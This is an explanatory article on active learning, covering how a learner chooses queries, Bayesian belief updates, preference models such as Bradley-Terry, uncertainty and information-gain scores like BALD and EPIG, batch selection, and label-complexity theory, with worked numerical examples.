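# Active learning: choosing which data to label, which states to visit and how to act so that others reveal more

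## What active learning is and what a learner can choose

In active learning, the learner chooses which evidence to obtain next. In a simple example, 1,000 points lie on a line. Every point before an unknown boundary has the label 0, every point after it has the label 1, and each label costs money. A learner who asks for the middle point's label can discard half the line whatever the answer, then repeat this with the half that remains. Ten labels are enough to find the boundary, because ten halvings cut 1,000 candidates down to one. If the learner instead labels 100 points at random, the nearest labelled point on each side of the boundary is about 10 points away on average, which leaves a gap of about 20 points where the boundary could lie. To find its exact place, a random sample has to include the points on both sides of it, and it takes about 700 labels to have an even chance of that.

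Bisection's advantage over random sampling grows with the precision required. To locate the flip to within a fraction ε of the line, bisection needs a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε), while random sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε (Price and Zhou, 2023, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*). Doubling the precision therefore requires one extra label with bisection and twice as many labels with random sampling. The example favours bisection, however, because there is only one flip and every label is correct. A single wrong label would permanently confine plain bisection to the wrong part of the line.

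Some vocabulary. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, defined the field broadly, as any learning in which the program has "some control over the inputs on which it trains". Passive learning is learning from evidence that the learner did not choose, usually a random sample. A query is a request for one piece of evidence, and whoever or whatever answers it is the oracle. The name suggests infallibility, but an oracle can be a tired annotator, a laboratory experiment or another model. The label budget is the number of queries the learner can afford, and it is often small. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives speech as an example: marking up the words in a recording can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking up the individual sounds 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. (Teachers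 also use the phrase "active learning" for a family of classroom methods, which are a separate subject.)

### Where queries come from

The line of 1,000 points is a pool, a stock of unlabelled datapoints from which the learner picks. In pool-based learning, the learner gives every point an acquisition score, a number for how useful its label would be, and asks for the label of the point with the best score. It then retrains with the new label included and repeats the process. Settles found this to be the most common setup in applied work, since many organisations already have large collections of documents or images and lack only the labels.

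In the stream setting, points arrive one at a time, and the learner must either request each point's label as it arrives or skip it. Suppose the same 1,000 points arrive in random order, and the learner requests a label only when a point falls between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1. By the end it has found exactly where the labels flip, using about 13 labels on average, three more than bisection. The learner never has to store or rank the whole pool, which matters on a device with little memory.

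The third possibility is to construct a query from scratch. On the line, this would mean asking about any position, including those where no datapoint lies. Constructed queries give the learner the most freedom, but they also caused the most trouble early on. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a neural network generate images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them sensibly. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, rejected constructed queries for text on the same grounds, because a text made up by an algorithm would probably be uninterpretable to a human teacher. Cohn and colleagues also worried that a learner that picks freely, without knowing which inputs occur in real life, might end up studying cases that hardly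 ever arise.

Using an experiment as the oracle avoids both the handwriting problem and the text problem. Settles describes the "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built in 2004 to work out the metabolism of yeast. Each query was a combination of a yeast mutant and a growth medium, the label was whether the mutant thrived, and a laboratory robot carried out the test. Choosing experiments actively cut the cost of materials threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredfold compared with choosing experiments at random. The threefold figure is the more useful comparison, because few researchers would choose experiments at random.

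The old objection to constructing queries no longer applies to text, because language models can write fluent questions and examples on demand. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model constructs the query, supplies the label, or does both. The game 20 Questions has become a standard test. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote up to 20 yes-or-no questions about a hidden animal or plant, and a second model, which was given the answer, acted as the oracle.

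### Beliefs and bits

To choose well, a learner needs some account of what it does not yet know. The usual one is a belief, a probability distribution over the hypotheses the learner considers possible. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after an answer:

P(h | answer) = P(answer | h) × P(h) / P(answer)

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the answer, and P(answer | h) is how likely that answer would be if h were true. For example, suppose the flip can be at one of four places on a line, A, B, C or D from left to right, each with probability 25%. The learner asks about a point between B and C, and the oracle is right 90% of the time. The answer is 1, which suggests that the flip is to the left of that point, at A or B. The overall chance of a 1 was 50%, so A and B each rise to 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 45%, while C and D each drop to 5%. Later answers can still raise the probability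 of C or D, whereas plain bisection would rule both out even if the answer was wrong.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a belief contains. For probabilities p it is the sum of −p log₂ p, measured in bits. Four equally likely places give 2 bits, the same as two fair yes-or-no questions. The 90% reliable answer reduced the entropy to 1.47 bits, whereas an error-free answer would have reduced it to 1. A query's information gain is the amount by which it is expected to reduce entropy. Entropy also explains why the long line needed ten labels. A flip that is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 places has an entropy of 9.97 bits, and a yes-or-no answer removes at most one bit on average, so no method of choosing queries can guarantee finding the flip with fewer than ten.

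In realistic problems nobody can list all the hypotheses, so the belief is an approximation. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, receives the answer, updates the belief and repeats. Hartmann and colleagues scored questions the same way. They had the model propose what the hidden object might be, discarded proposals that contradicted earlier answers, and asked for more, in up to three further rounds, if too few remained. They used fifteen candidates to represent everything the object could be. If the right object is not among them, a question can score highly without helping to find it.

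### What another agent wants

Much of active learning concerns facts about an agent, especially what it wants, rather than labels, which are facts about datapoints. A state is the situation an agent is in, which determines what its actions can lead to. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. A reward function scores outcomes and so represents what the agent wants. The learner sees the agent's actions and tries to infer the reward function from them.

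*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a small grid that has a rug and a goal. The reward function has three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, not getting it dirty, and reaching the goal. If a person compares a route across the rug with a route around it, their answer gives information about their preferences regarding the rug, but not about how much they care about reaching the goal, because both routes end there. A demonstration, in which the person walks whatever route they like, rules out more possible weights, because they have in effect rejected every other route, including those that never reach the goal.

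People slip up, change their minds and misjudge, so a single choice cannot settle what someone wants. The standard way to allow for this is the noisily rational model of choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / [sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all options c′]

The number β stands for how reliably the agent picks what is best for it. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. With just two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula:

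P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A person chooses an option worth 1 more than the alternative 73% of the time, and an option worth 2 more 88% of the time. The formula gives P(answer | h) for Bayes' rule, where each hypothesis h is a reward function. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, walking round the rug is worth 2 more to the person than walking across it. Under the second, the person is indifferent. If the person walks round, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 64%, and a second walk round raises it to 76%.

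The same formula is heavily used to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 pairs, and the developers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward function to these pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences never run in a circle, one number captures everything that matters about an option, only the difference between the two numbers counts, and it makes no difference who is judging. Real annotators often break these assumptions. In the version with many options, the odds between two options also stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) names. This can produce wrong predictions. Suppose someone picks tea half the time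 and coffee half the time. If we add a second, identical pot of coffee, the model predicts that they will pick tea only a third of the time, even though the extra pot gives them no reason to drink less tea.

Two other weaknesses matter more for a learner that picks its own evidence. First, the learner has to guess which options a person was choosing among in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function. For example, someone who takes the long way because they never noticed the side door will seem to enjoy the walk. Second, Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe agents that are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that it models failure to do what is best, rather than learning or exploration. To study an agent that learns, the paper has to add the assumption that the agent's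 estimate of its own rewards gets closer to the truth over time.

People still use the model despite all this, mostly because it is easy to compute with and a surprising choice shifts the belief a little without overturning it. Jeon and colleagues also give a justification of a sort. If all we know about an agent is that its choices are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available, the exponential form is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that.

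### Labels, questions and actions

In the example of points on a line, the learner chooses which datapoint to label. Labelling a datapoint doesn't move the point where the labels change, so the choice affects only how much the labelling costs.

With a person as the source, the learner chooses which question to ask or which state to watch the person act in. This choice has more influence on what comes back. If the person starts where the rug is nowhere near their route to the goal, they will reveal nothing about rugs, however long the learner watches. If the shortest route crosses the rug, a single walk is informative. Questions also vary in how much they reveal, and one that would be ideal for an error-free oracle can be a poor one for a person, since it may ask them to judge between two things they can barely tell apart.

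Finally, a learner can act in the world and so change what others do. A shop that has always charged the same price has no record of what its customers would do at a higher one. The owner can find out by raising the price for a week, but loses sales by doing so. Unlike points on a line, customers can also react to the experiment itself. Those who work out what the owner is doing may wait for the price to come down. They may even change their minds about what the product is worth, in which case the owner has altered the preference the experiment was supposed to measure.

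### Origins

The mathematics of choosing evidence is older than machine learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of information in communication channels to experiments, scoring each by how much it adds to what someone already knew. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to "gain knowledge about the world", not to reach a decision. In engineering, Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced dual control, in which a controller's actions both steer a system and give the controller information about it.

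Methods for choosing which data to label for a classifier developed in the early 1990s. Cohn and colleagues used what they called the region of uncertainty, the inputs on which two rules can disagree even though both fit every label so far. They trained one neural network to mark as little as possible as positive and another to mark as much as possible, and requested labels only where the two networks disagreed. In predicting whether an electrical grid was safe from overload, this gave an error of 4.21% with 2,500 labelled cases, compared with 4.82% when the cases were chosen at random. They also tried a method that needed less computation, which requested labels wherever a single network's output was close to the boundary between positive and negative. This method could fail when the task was to learn two separate triangles and the first random sample happened to miss one of them. The network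 then misclassified that whole area with outputs far from the boundary, so the method never requested labels there.

Lewis and Gale still used a single classifier, because it needed little computation and worked with almost any learning method. They called the approach uncertainty sampling. Their pool was 319,463 titles of news stories, and the task was to recognise ten subjects, most of them so rare that a thousand random titles would contain only one or two examples. Starting from three examples of a subject, the program repeatedly picked four titles whose estimated probability of belonging was near 50% and looked up their labels. Fewer than 1,000 labels chosen this way usually did as well as 100,000 or more random ones, and in some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels. This comparison probably overstates the advantage. On six of the ten subjects, the 999 chosen titles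 produced a better classifier than the entire pool did, which should not happen if the program uses its data properly. Lewis and Gale suspected that it kept too many words as features when the training set was large, which would have made random sampling look worse than it was.

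## What makes a datapoint informative

Which points a learner chooses to label depends on what its acquisition score measures. For example, suppose a learner is considering two models, each a rule that gives every point a probability of having the label 1. The learner assigns each model a probability of 50%. At point A, both models give 0.5. At point B, one model gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. At point C, they give 0.9 and 0.5. The learner can request only one label.

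B is the best choice if the learner wants to know which model is right. At A, both models give 0 and 1 equal probability, so neither answer favours one model over the other. At B, a 1 is nine times as likely under the first model as under the second, and a 0 favours the second by the same ratio. C is in between, since a 0 favours the second model by five to one but a 1 favours the first by less than two to one.

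### How unsure the learner is about the label

The simplest scores use only the learner's overall prediction, which is the average of the two models: 0.5 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.7 at C. If p₁ is the probability of the most likely label and p₂ that of the runner-up, the three usual scores are:

least confidence = 1 − p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = sum of −p log₂ p over all labels

The learner picks the point with the highest least-confidence score, the highest entropy or the smallest margin. A and B both have a least-confidence score of 0.5, a margin of 0 and an entropy of 1 bit. C has a least-confidence score of 0.3, a margin of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. With two labels, all three measures always rank points in the same order, because each depends only on how close the predicted probability is to 50%.

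With more than two labels, margin, entropy and least confidence can rank datapoints differently. Suppose a model gives one photo a 50% chance of being a cat, 50% a dog and 0% a horse, and gives another photo 40%, 30% and 30%. The first photo is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.1), but the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.57 bits against 1) and by least confidence (0.6 against 0.5). Margin fits best when the aim is to get the top label right, since it depends only on the two most probable labels. Entropy also includes uncertainty among labels the model would never predict, which can add up when there are hundreds of them.

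These scores need only one prediction per point, and they work well when labels contain little noise, because points with predictions near 50% then lie near the boundary between the labels. Settles illustrates this with 400 points in two overlapping clouds. Thirty labels chosen by uncertainty gave a classifier with 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for thirty random ones. But none of the three scores distinguishes A from B. If a pool contains many points like A, the learner may use all its queries on points whose labels are random.

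### How much the models disagree

To tell A from B, the learner has to look at the models separately. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) did this for problems where the labels contain no errors and some rule fits them all. Its algorithm draws an even number of rules at random from the version space, the set of rules that fit every label so far. It then finds an input that half of this committee labels positive and half negative, asks for its label, and draws a new committee.

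An even split is best because any query divides the version space into rules that predict a 1 and rules that predict a 0, and the answer eliminates one side. If a fraction v of the space predicts a 1, the expected information gain is

−v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂ (1 − v)

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when v is one half. For most models nobody can calculate v, but the committee's vote gives an estimate of it.

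On the line of 1,000 points, this amounts to bisection with a rough guess at the middle. A committee of two is two random guesses at where the labels change, and asking about a random point between them gains 0.82 bits on average. Labeling a point chosen at random from the whole line gains less as the learner closes in on the boundary, because the learner almost always knows the answer already. Once only 20 points are in doubt, it gains about 0.014 bits on average. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that if a committee of two keeps gaining at least some fixed amount per query, the error falls exponentially. But as the models improve, they disagree less often, so the learner has to go through more inputs to find one that splits them.

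When labels are noisy, counting votes isn't enough. Two models that give 0.51 and 0.49 vote in opposite directions, just like two that give 0.9 and 0.1, but in the first case a label would provide only 0.0003 bits about which model is right. Settles describes two ways to score disagreement. Vote entropy is the entropy of the vote shares, so it is 1 bit in both cases. The other way compares each model's probabilities with the committee's average, using a measure of the difference between two distributions called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

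disagreement = average over models m of [sum over labels y of P(y | m) log₂ (P(y | m) / P(y))]

This gives 0 bits at A, 0.53 at B and 0.15 at C. If the committee is a random sample from the learner's belief, the formula estimates how much the label would reveal about the model.

### Information gain and the two kinds of uncertainty

Lindley's measure of what an experiment teaches can also be applied directly to the choice of data, as MacKay (1992) did in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. The score is the label's information gain about the model:

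information gain = H[belief] − average over answers y of H[belief after y]

H is entropy, and the average weights each answer by the probability the learner assigns to it. At B, the belief starts at 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Either answer moves it to 90/10, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

This calculation quickly becomes expensive. With 10,000 points in the pool and ten possible labels, the learner would have to work out 100,000 updated beliefs before each query, and a belief about a neural network covers a huge number of parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the fact that information is symmetric: the label reveals as much about the model as the model would reveal about the label. They called the resulting score BALD, for Bayesian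 active learning by disagreement:

BALD = H[y] − average over models θ of H[y | θ]

At B, the first term is 1 bit, because the overall prediction is 0.5. The second is 0.47 bits, because each model on its own is fairly sure of the label. The difference is again 0.53 bits, but calculating it this way takes only the learner's current belief and some predictions. With a neural network, people usually approximate the belief with a few separately trained networks, or with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network for each prediction. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) ran each input through a network 100 times with dropout and treated the results as the predictions of 100 models.

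The formula also separates two kinds of uncertainty. H[y] is the total uncertainty about the label. The second term is the irreducible part, which would remain even if the learner knew the right model. The difference between them is the reducible part, which more data can reduce.

| Point | The two models' predictions | Total uncertainty (bits) | Irreducible (bits) | Reducible: information gain (bits) |
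|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Houlsby and colleagues compared entropy, committee votes and BALD as ways of choosing points on artificial data with a block of randomly labelled points right on the boundary between two classes. BALD did well and the other two did poorly. But on many of their real datasets, entropy did just as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Whether BALD is worth its extra complexity depends on how noisy the labels are.

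The same idea applies to numerical predictions, such as a temperature. Settles describes a method by Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) that splits the expected squared error into measurement noise, bias from using the wrong type of model, and variance, which is how much the prediction would change if the learner had received different training data. Extra labels reduce only the variance, so the method picks the query expected to reduce it most.

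All of this assumes that one of the learner's models is right. MacKay warned of all the information-based criteria in his paper that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness". Suppose the labels at B in our example are coin flips, so that both models are wrong. Every 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by nine, and every 0 divides them by nine. After 100 labels, the numbers of 1s and 0s will differ by about 8 on average, and a difference of 8 gives odds of 43 million to one. The learner will therefore usually end up almost certain of one of two false models. Which uncertainty the learner counts as irreducible also depends on what it can observe. The label of a blurry photo may be a coin flip under every model the learner is considering, yet easy to predict if the learner also knew where the photo was taken.

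### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD measures information about the model, some of which may be useless. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an extreme example. A learner wants to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1, but takes its readings at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on up to a million. Under their model, points that far apart are practically unrelated. Each reading provides half a bit about the curve as a whole, so a thousand readings provide about 500 bits, but almost none of that information is about the part between 0 and 1.

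Real pools can cause the same problem. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, Bickford Smith and colleagues used BALD to choose from a pool of 100,000 points, and it did much worse than random selection. It kept choosing points at the far edges, where the model was most uncertain but test cases almost never fell. Larger pools made the results worse because they contained more of these remote points. This is awkward for active learning, since people would most like help deciding what to label when the pool is huge and messy.

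Their alternative is expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The learner first specifies which inputs it will have to make predictions for, usually by supplying a sample of them. It then scores a candidate by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label y* of a random target input x*:

EPIG = average over targets x* and answers y of (H[y*] − H[y* after y])

Suppose the learner in our example can query B but only needs to predict the label at C. Its prediction for C is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. If B's label is 1, the prediction for C rises to 0.86 and the entropy falls to 0.58 bits. If B's label is 0, the prediction drops to 0.54 and the entropy rises to almost 1 bit, so the learner has learnt something but is less sure about C. On average, the query reduces uncertainty about C's label by 0.09 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for uncertainty about which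 model is right. If the learner needed predictions only at a point where both models give 0.9, the query would not reduce its uncertainty there at all. *When, Where, How* (2026) states the general rule that the score is zero exactly when no possible label would change the target prediction.

EPIG is about as old as the idea of choosing data for their information about the model. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to MacKay, who called it mean marginal information gain, but most later work used information about the model instead. For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the learner has to pair every candidate with a sample of targets. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also takes no account of learning a model's hyperparameters, the settings that control, for instance, how quickly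 a curve can bend. If those settings are wrong, the learner's estimates of its own uncertainty are wrong too, which makes every score that relies on them less reliable.

Instead of measuring information at all, a learner can estimate how many mistakes it would make after getting a label. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, did this for sorting documents. Their program took a candidate document, pretended it had a particular label, retrained the classifier with that label included, and estimated the error that would remain across the pool. It repeated this for every possible label, and averaged the results according to how likely the current classifier considered each label:

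expected error = sum over labels y of P(y) × (estimated error across the pool after training on y)

The program then requested a label for the document with the lowest expected error. Since the true labels in the pool are unknown, it had to estimate the error from the classifier's uncertainty. A label therefore scores well if it makes the classifier more certain, even if the classifier is wrong.

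This method needed 16 queries to reach 77% accuracy at telling apart messages from two computer newsgroups, while a committee method that favoured typical documents needed 68. On average, 9.8 of the first ten documents it picked were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, which are sensible choices because they contain much of a group's vocabulary. Retraining for every candidate and every label would normally take far too long, but Roy and McCallum used a simple classifier that could be updated by changing a few word counts, and considered only 250 random candidates at a time. Bickford Smith and colleagues showed that, for classification, EPIG amounts to minimising the same kind of expected error, measured by entropy, but without retraining the model for each candidate.

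Roy and McCallum also tried estimating the error as the expected number of wrong labels, and found that this did no better than random selection. They had no explanation, but our example suggests one. Before the query at B, the learner's estimated chance of being wrong about C is 30%. Afterwards it is either 14% or 46%, with equal probability, which still averages 30%. The expected number of mistakes falls only if some answer would change the learner's predicted label, and a single answer rarely does that. Most candidates would then have nearly the same score, so the choice between them would be almost arbitrary. Entropy avoids this problem because it also reflects changes in confidence.

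Newer models reduce the computation these calculations require. *When, Where, How* computes EPIG with a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts missing labels in a new table from the labelled rows in its input. To see how a label would change the predictions, the learner adds the row to the input with each possible label in turn and compares the results, without retraining the network.

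### Outliers that a model cannot learn from

A point can have a high score and still be a waste of a label because it resembles nothing else in the pool. One remedy that Settles describes is to multiply a point's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool:

density-weighted score = base score × (average similarity to the pool)^β

A larger β puts more weight on being typical. This helps with isolated points, but not with outliers that come in large groups.

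In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found such groups in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. The active learning methods they studied kept choosing questions that required reading text in the image or knowing facts the image did not show. People could answer these questions, but the models failed to learn from the answers. Karamcheti and colleagues called these questions collective outliers and said they were the reason a wide range of methods did no better than random selection. The more of these questions they removed from the pool, the fewer labels active learning needed.

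In principle, information gain should rule out labels that teach the learner nothing, because their gain is zero. In practice, the learner has to estimate the gain from an approximate belief. If a set of networks cannot read text, each will guess differently at what a sign says, and their disagreement will look just like reducible uncertainty, even though they will still be guessing after a thousand labelled signs. The calculation assumes that the networks can update on each label by Bayes' rule, which they can't. A practical check is to see whether labels of a certain type have improved predictions on other examples of that type, and to stop collecting them if they haven't.

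### Choosing several points at once

So far the learner has requested one label at a time and updated its belief after each answer. With a large neural network, that would mean hours of retraining for every label while annotators wait. Most systems therefore request labels in batches. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual shortcut at the time, which was to score each point separately and pick the highest-scoring ones.

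The top points are often near-copies of each other, so their labels give overlapping information. Suppose the pool contains ten near-copies of B, each with an information gain of 0.53 bits. These gains sum to 5.3 bits, but the learner is only choosing between two models, so there is only 1 bit to learn. Two labels at B are worth 0.74 bits, three are worth 0.86, and all ten are worth 0.997, so the last seven together add only about 0.14 bits.

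The remedy in *BatchBALD* is to score the batch as a whole, by the information that all its labels together would provide about the model:

joint information gain = H[y₁, …, y_b] − average over models θ of H[y₁, …, y_b | θ]

The first term is the entropy of the whole list of labels, so it accounts for overlap between points. If the labels of two points tend to go together, knowing one makes the other less surprising, so the entropy of the pair is less than the sum of their separate entropies.

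Suppose the learner also has to settle a second, unrelated question, and a label at another point, D, would provide 0.28 bits about it. Adding separate scores ranks two labels at B (1.06 bits) above one each at B and D (0.81 bits). The joint score is only 0.74 bits for the two labels at B but still 0.81 for B and D, so it ranks B and D first. Without the second question, the joint score would still favor a second label at B over one at C, because a repeat would help correct for noise in the first label.

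There are too many possible batches to check them all, so the learner builds one step by step. It starts with the best single point, then repeatedly adds whichever point increases the joint gain most until the batch is full. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible batch's gain, because the gain from adding a given point never increases as the batch grows. Larger batches also make the joint entropy harder to calculate, because the number of possible label combinations grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 combinations, but ten labels with ten options each have 10 billion, so the learner has to estimate the entropy from a sample.

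A second approach ignores the model's uncertainty and tries to cover the pool. Sener and Savarese (2018), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a core-set, a small group of points such that every point in the pool is close to one of them. They measured closeness by the network's internal description of each image. A simple version of the method repeatedly adds to the batch the point whose nearest labelled or chosen point is furthest away. This avoids choosing near-copies, because the second copy is never far from the first, but it tends to choose outliers. If the pool has points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and only 0 is labelled, the method chooses 10 next, although most of the data is at the other end. It also covers regions that the model already predicts perfectly.

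Ash and colleagues (2020) combined uncertainty with variety in a method called BADGE. Neural networks learn by following gradients, lists of numbers that say how much and in which direction each parameter should change. Settles describes an earlier score, expected gradient length, which ranks a point by how large a change its label is expected to cause. BADGE uses the direction as well as the size, in three steps:

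1. For each point, pretend that the network's most likely label is correct.
2. Calculate the gradient that this label would produce in the network's last layer. If the network is already confident, the gradient is close to zero. If it is unsure, the gradient is long, and its direction depends on what the input looks like to the network.
3. Build the batch by picking points at random, where the chance of picking a point is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.

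Near-copies have almost the same gradient, so once one of them is in the batch, the others are unlikely to be added. Points the network is already confident about all have gradients near zero, so they rarely take up more than a small part of the batch. BADGE needs only one network and no list of label combinations, but it has the same weakness as entropy. A point like A, where the right prediction is 50%, has a long gradient however much data the learner has. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG did better than BADGE on images of handwritten digits.

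Simpler methods are easier to run for very large batches. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Cluster-Margin, which Citovsky and colleagues developed in 2021 for batches of 100,000 to a million points. Cluster-Margin sorts the whole pool into clusters once at the start. In each round, it finds the points the model is least confident about, then takes them from different clusters in turn.

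### Small budgets and large budgets

A score based on a model's uncertainty is unreliable when the model is poor. A classifier trained on only ten labels may be confidently wrong about most of the pool and unsure about points that don't matter. Researchers call this the cold start problem. The obvious remedy is to choose the first points at random, but one can also argue for labeling typical points first and unusual ones later.

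Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of easy and hard images, and the learner starts with an error rate of 50% on both. Each label for an easy image halves the error on easy images, while each label for a hard image reduces the error on hard images by a tenth. The first three easy labels cut the error on easy images by 25, 12.5 and 6.25 percentage points. A first hard label would cut the error on hard images by only 5 points, so a learner that can request only three labels should use them all on easy images. A fourth easy label would cut the error by just 3.1 points, so the fourth label should go to a hard image, and a learner that can request 50 labels should use most of them on hard images.

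Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) proved in *Active Learning on a Budget* that, for a simplified learner, typical points are the best ones to label when labels are few, and unusual points when labels are many. They found the same pattern in neural networks. How many labels count as few varies by task, depending on how quickly the learner masters the easy part. Their method for small budgets, TypiClust, starts from a network trained without labels to place similar images close together. It sorts the images into clusters, finds the largest clusters that don't yet contain a label, and picks the most typical image from each, the one with the smallest average distance to its neighbours.

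Tests of this idea give mixed results. In *k-Volume*, Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026) found that TypiClust did best on handwritten digits, but only between about 60 and 110 labels. It came last throughout in a simulation where one class was much more common than the others. Large clusters are likely to belong to the common class, so a method that starts with them will be slow to find the rare classes. Mohan and colleagues let networks with random, untrained weights pick the first images, and picking those with the lowest confidence mostly worked better than picking those with the highest. This shows that a learner can manage without a trained model at the start. It doesn't show that hard images are better to begin with than typical ones, because an untrained network's confidence has little to do with how typical an image is or how hard it is to classify.

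If the best strategy changes as labels accumulate, the learner needs to know when to switch, and it can't try both strategies without paying for the labels twice. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2025), in *Uncertainty Herding*, proposed a single score that changes gradually from one strategy to the other. For a set of labelled points L, the score is

uncertainty coverage = average over the pool of [uncertainty at x × similarity of x to the nearest point in L]

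The learner adds whichever point increases this average most. Early on, it corrects the model's unreliable confidence, which makes the uncertainty nearly equal everywhere, and it counts even fairly distant points as similar. Points with many neighbours then score highest, so the learner picks typical ones. As labels accumulate, the uncertainty estimates differ more between points, and the learner counts only closer points as similar. Eventually each point covers little more than itself, and the score is almost the same as in uncertainty sampling. Covering the pool also prevents near-copies in a batch, because a second copy covers nothing new. How the method handles noise depends on the chosen uncertainty measure. With entropy, it still favours points like A.

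Tron and colleagues use a simpler method, k-Volume, which has no explicit change of strategy. It measures the distance from each unlabelled point to its kth nearest neighbour, calculates the volume of a ball with that radius, and picks points at random with probability proportional to the volume. Points in sparse areas have larger balls, so they are more likely to be picked. Suppose 900 points are spread over the left half of a line and 100 over the right half. Random sampling takes 90% of its labels from the left. With k-Volume, each point on the right is nine times as likely to be picked as one on the left, so the two halves get equal numbers of labels. Tron and colleagues proved that as the pool grows, the distribution of a single pick becomes uniform over the region where data occurs. The proof requires k to grow with the pool, but they kept it at four in their experiments.

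If distances are measured between inputs, the method doesn't use what the model has learned. Tron and colleagues therefore also applied it to the model's predicted probabilities. Confident predictions cluster near 0 and 1, and uncertain ones are spread out between them, so sampling evenly across the predictions selects a higher proportion of the uncertain points while still including some confident ones. This version was among the best in nearly all their tests, with both balanced and unbalanced classes, and was about six times faster than TypiClust on a dataset with 100 types of image. TypiClust still did better on handwritten digits in the narrow range of small budgets. Because this version uses only the overall prediction, it also cannot distinguish A from B, which both have a prediction of 0.5.

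## How many labels active learning can save in theory

Label complexity is the number of labels a method needs to reach a given error rate with a given confidence, such as at most 1% error with 95% confidence. When the task is to find one boundary on a line and the labels have no errors, the label complexity of reaching error rate ε grows as log(1/ε) with bisection and as 1/ε with random sampling. Since the 1990s, theorists have tried to determine which other problems allow a similar saving. This depends mostly on which rules the learner considers and whether any of them gets every label right.

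### Asking only where the remaining rules disagree

Theorists call a problem realizable when one of the candidate rules gets every label right. In this case, each label eliminates all the rules that contradict it. The rules that remain form the version space, and the inputs on which at least two of them disagree form the region of disagreement. Outside that region, all the remaining rules predict the same label. One of them is the true rule, so that label must be correct and the learner doesn't need to request it.

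The algorithm of Cohn and colleagues, usually called CAL after its three inventors, uses this fact and nothing else:

1. Take the next unlabelled point.
2. Check whether any two rules in the version space disagree about it.
3. If they do, request the label and drop every rule that gets it wrong. If they don't, move on.

CAL is the algorithm that found the boundary with about 13 labels when the 1,000 points arrived one at a time. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) says such methods are sometimes called "mellow" because they don't search for especially informative points. CAL requests a label even if only one rule in a million predicts a different label from the rest.

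Cohn and colleagues did not work out how many labels CAL needs in general. Hanneke did so in 2007 with a number called the disagreement coefficient. Let B(h, r) be the set of rules that disagree with the true rule h on at most a share r of the data. The coefficient is

θ = largest value, over all r, of [share of the data on which rules in B(h, r) disagree] / r

For a single boundary on a line, the rules in B(h, r) have boundaries within r of the true one. They can disagree only within a stretch of length 2r, so θ is 2.

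The other number that matters is the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way: 1 for a single boundary with 0s on the left, and 2 for intervals. Ignoring some smaller logarithmic factors, CAL's label complexity is at most about

θ × d × log(1/ε)

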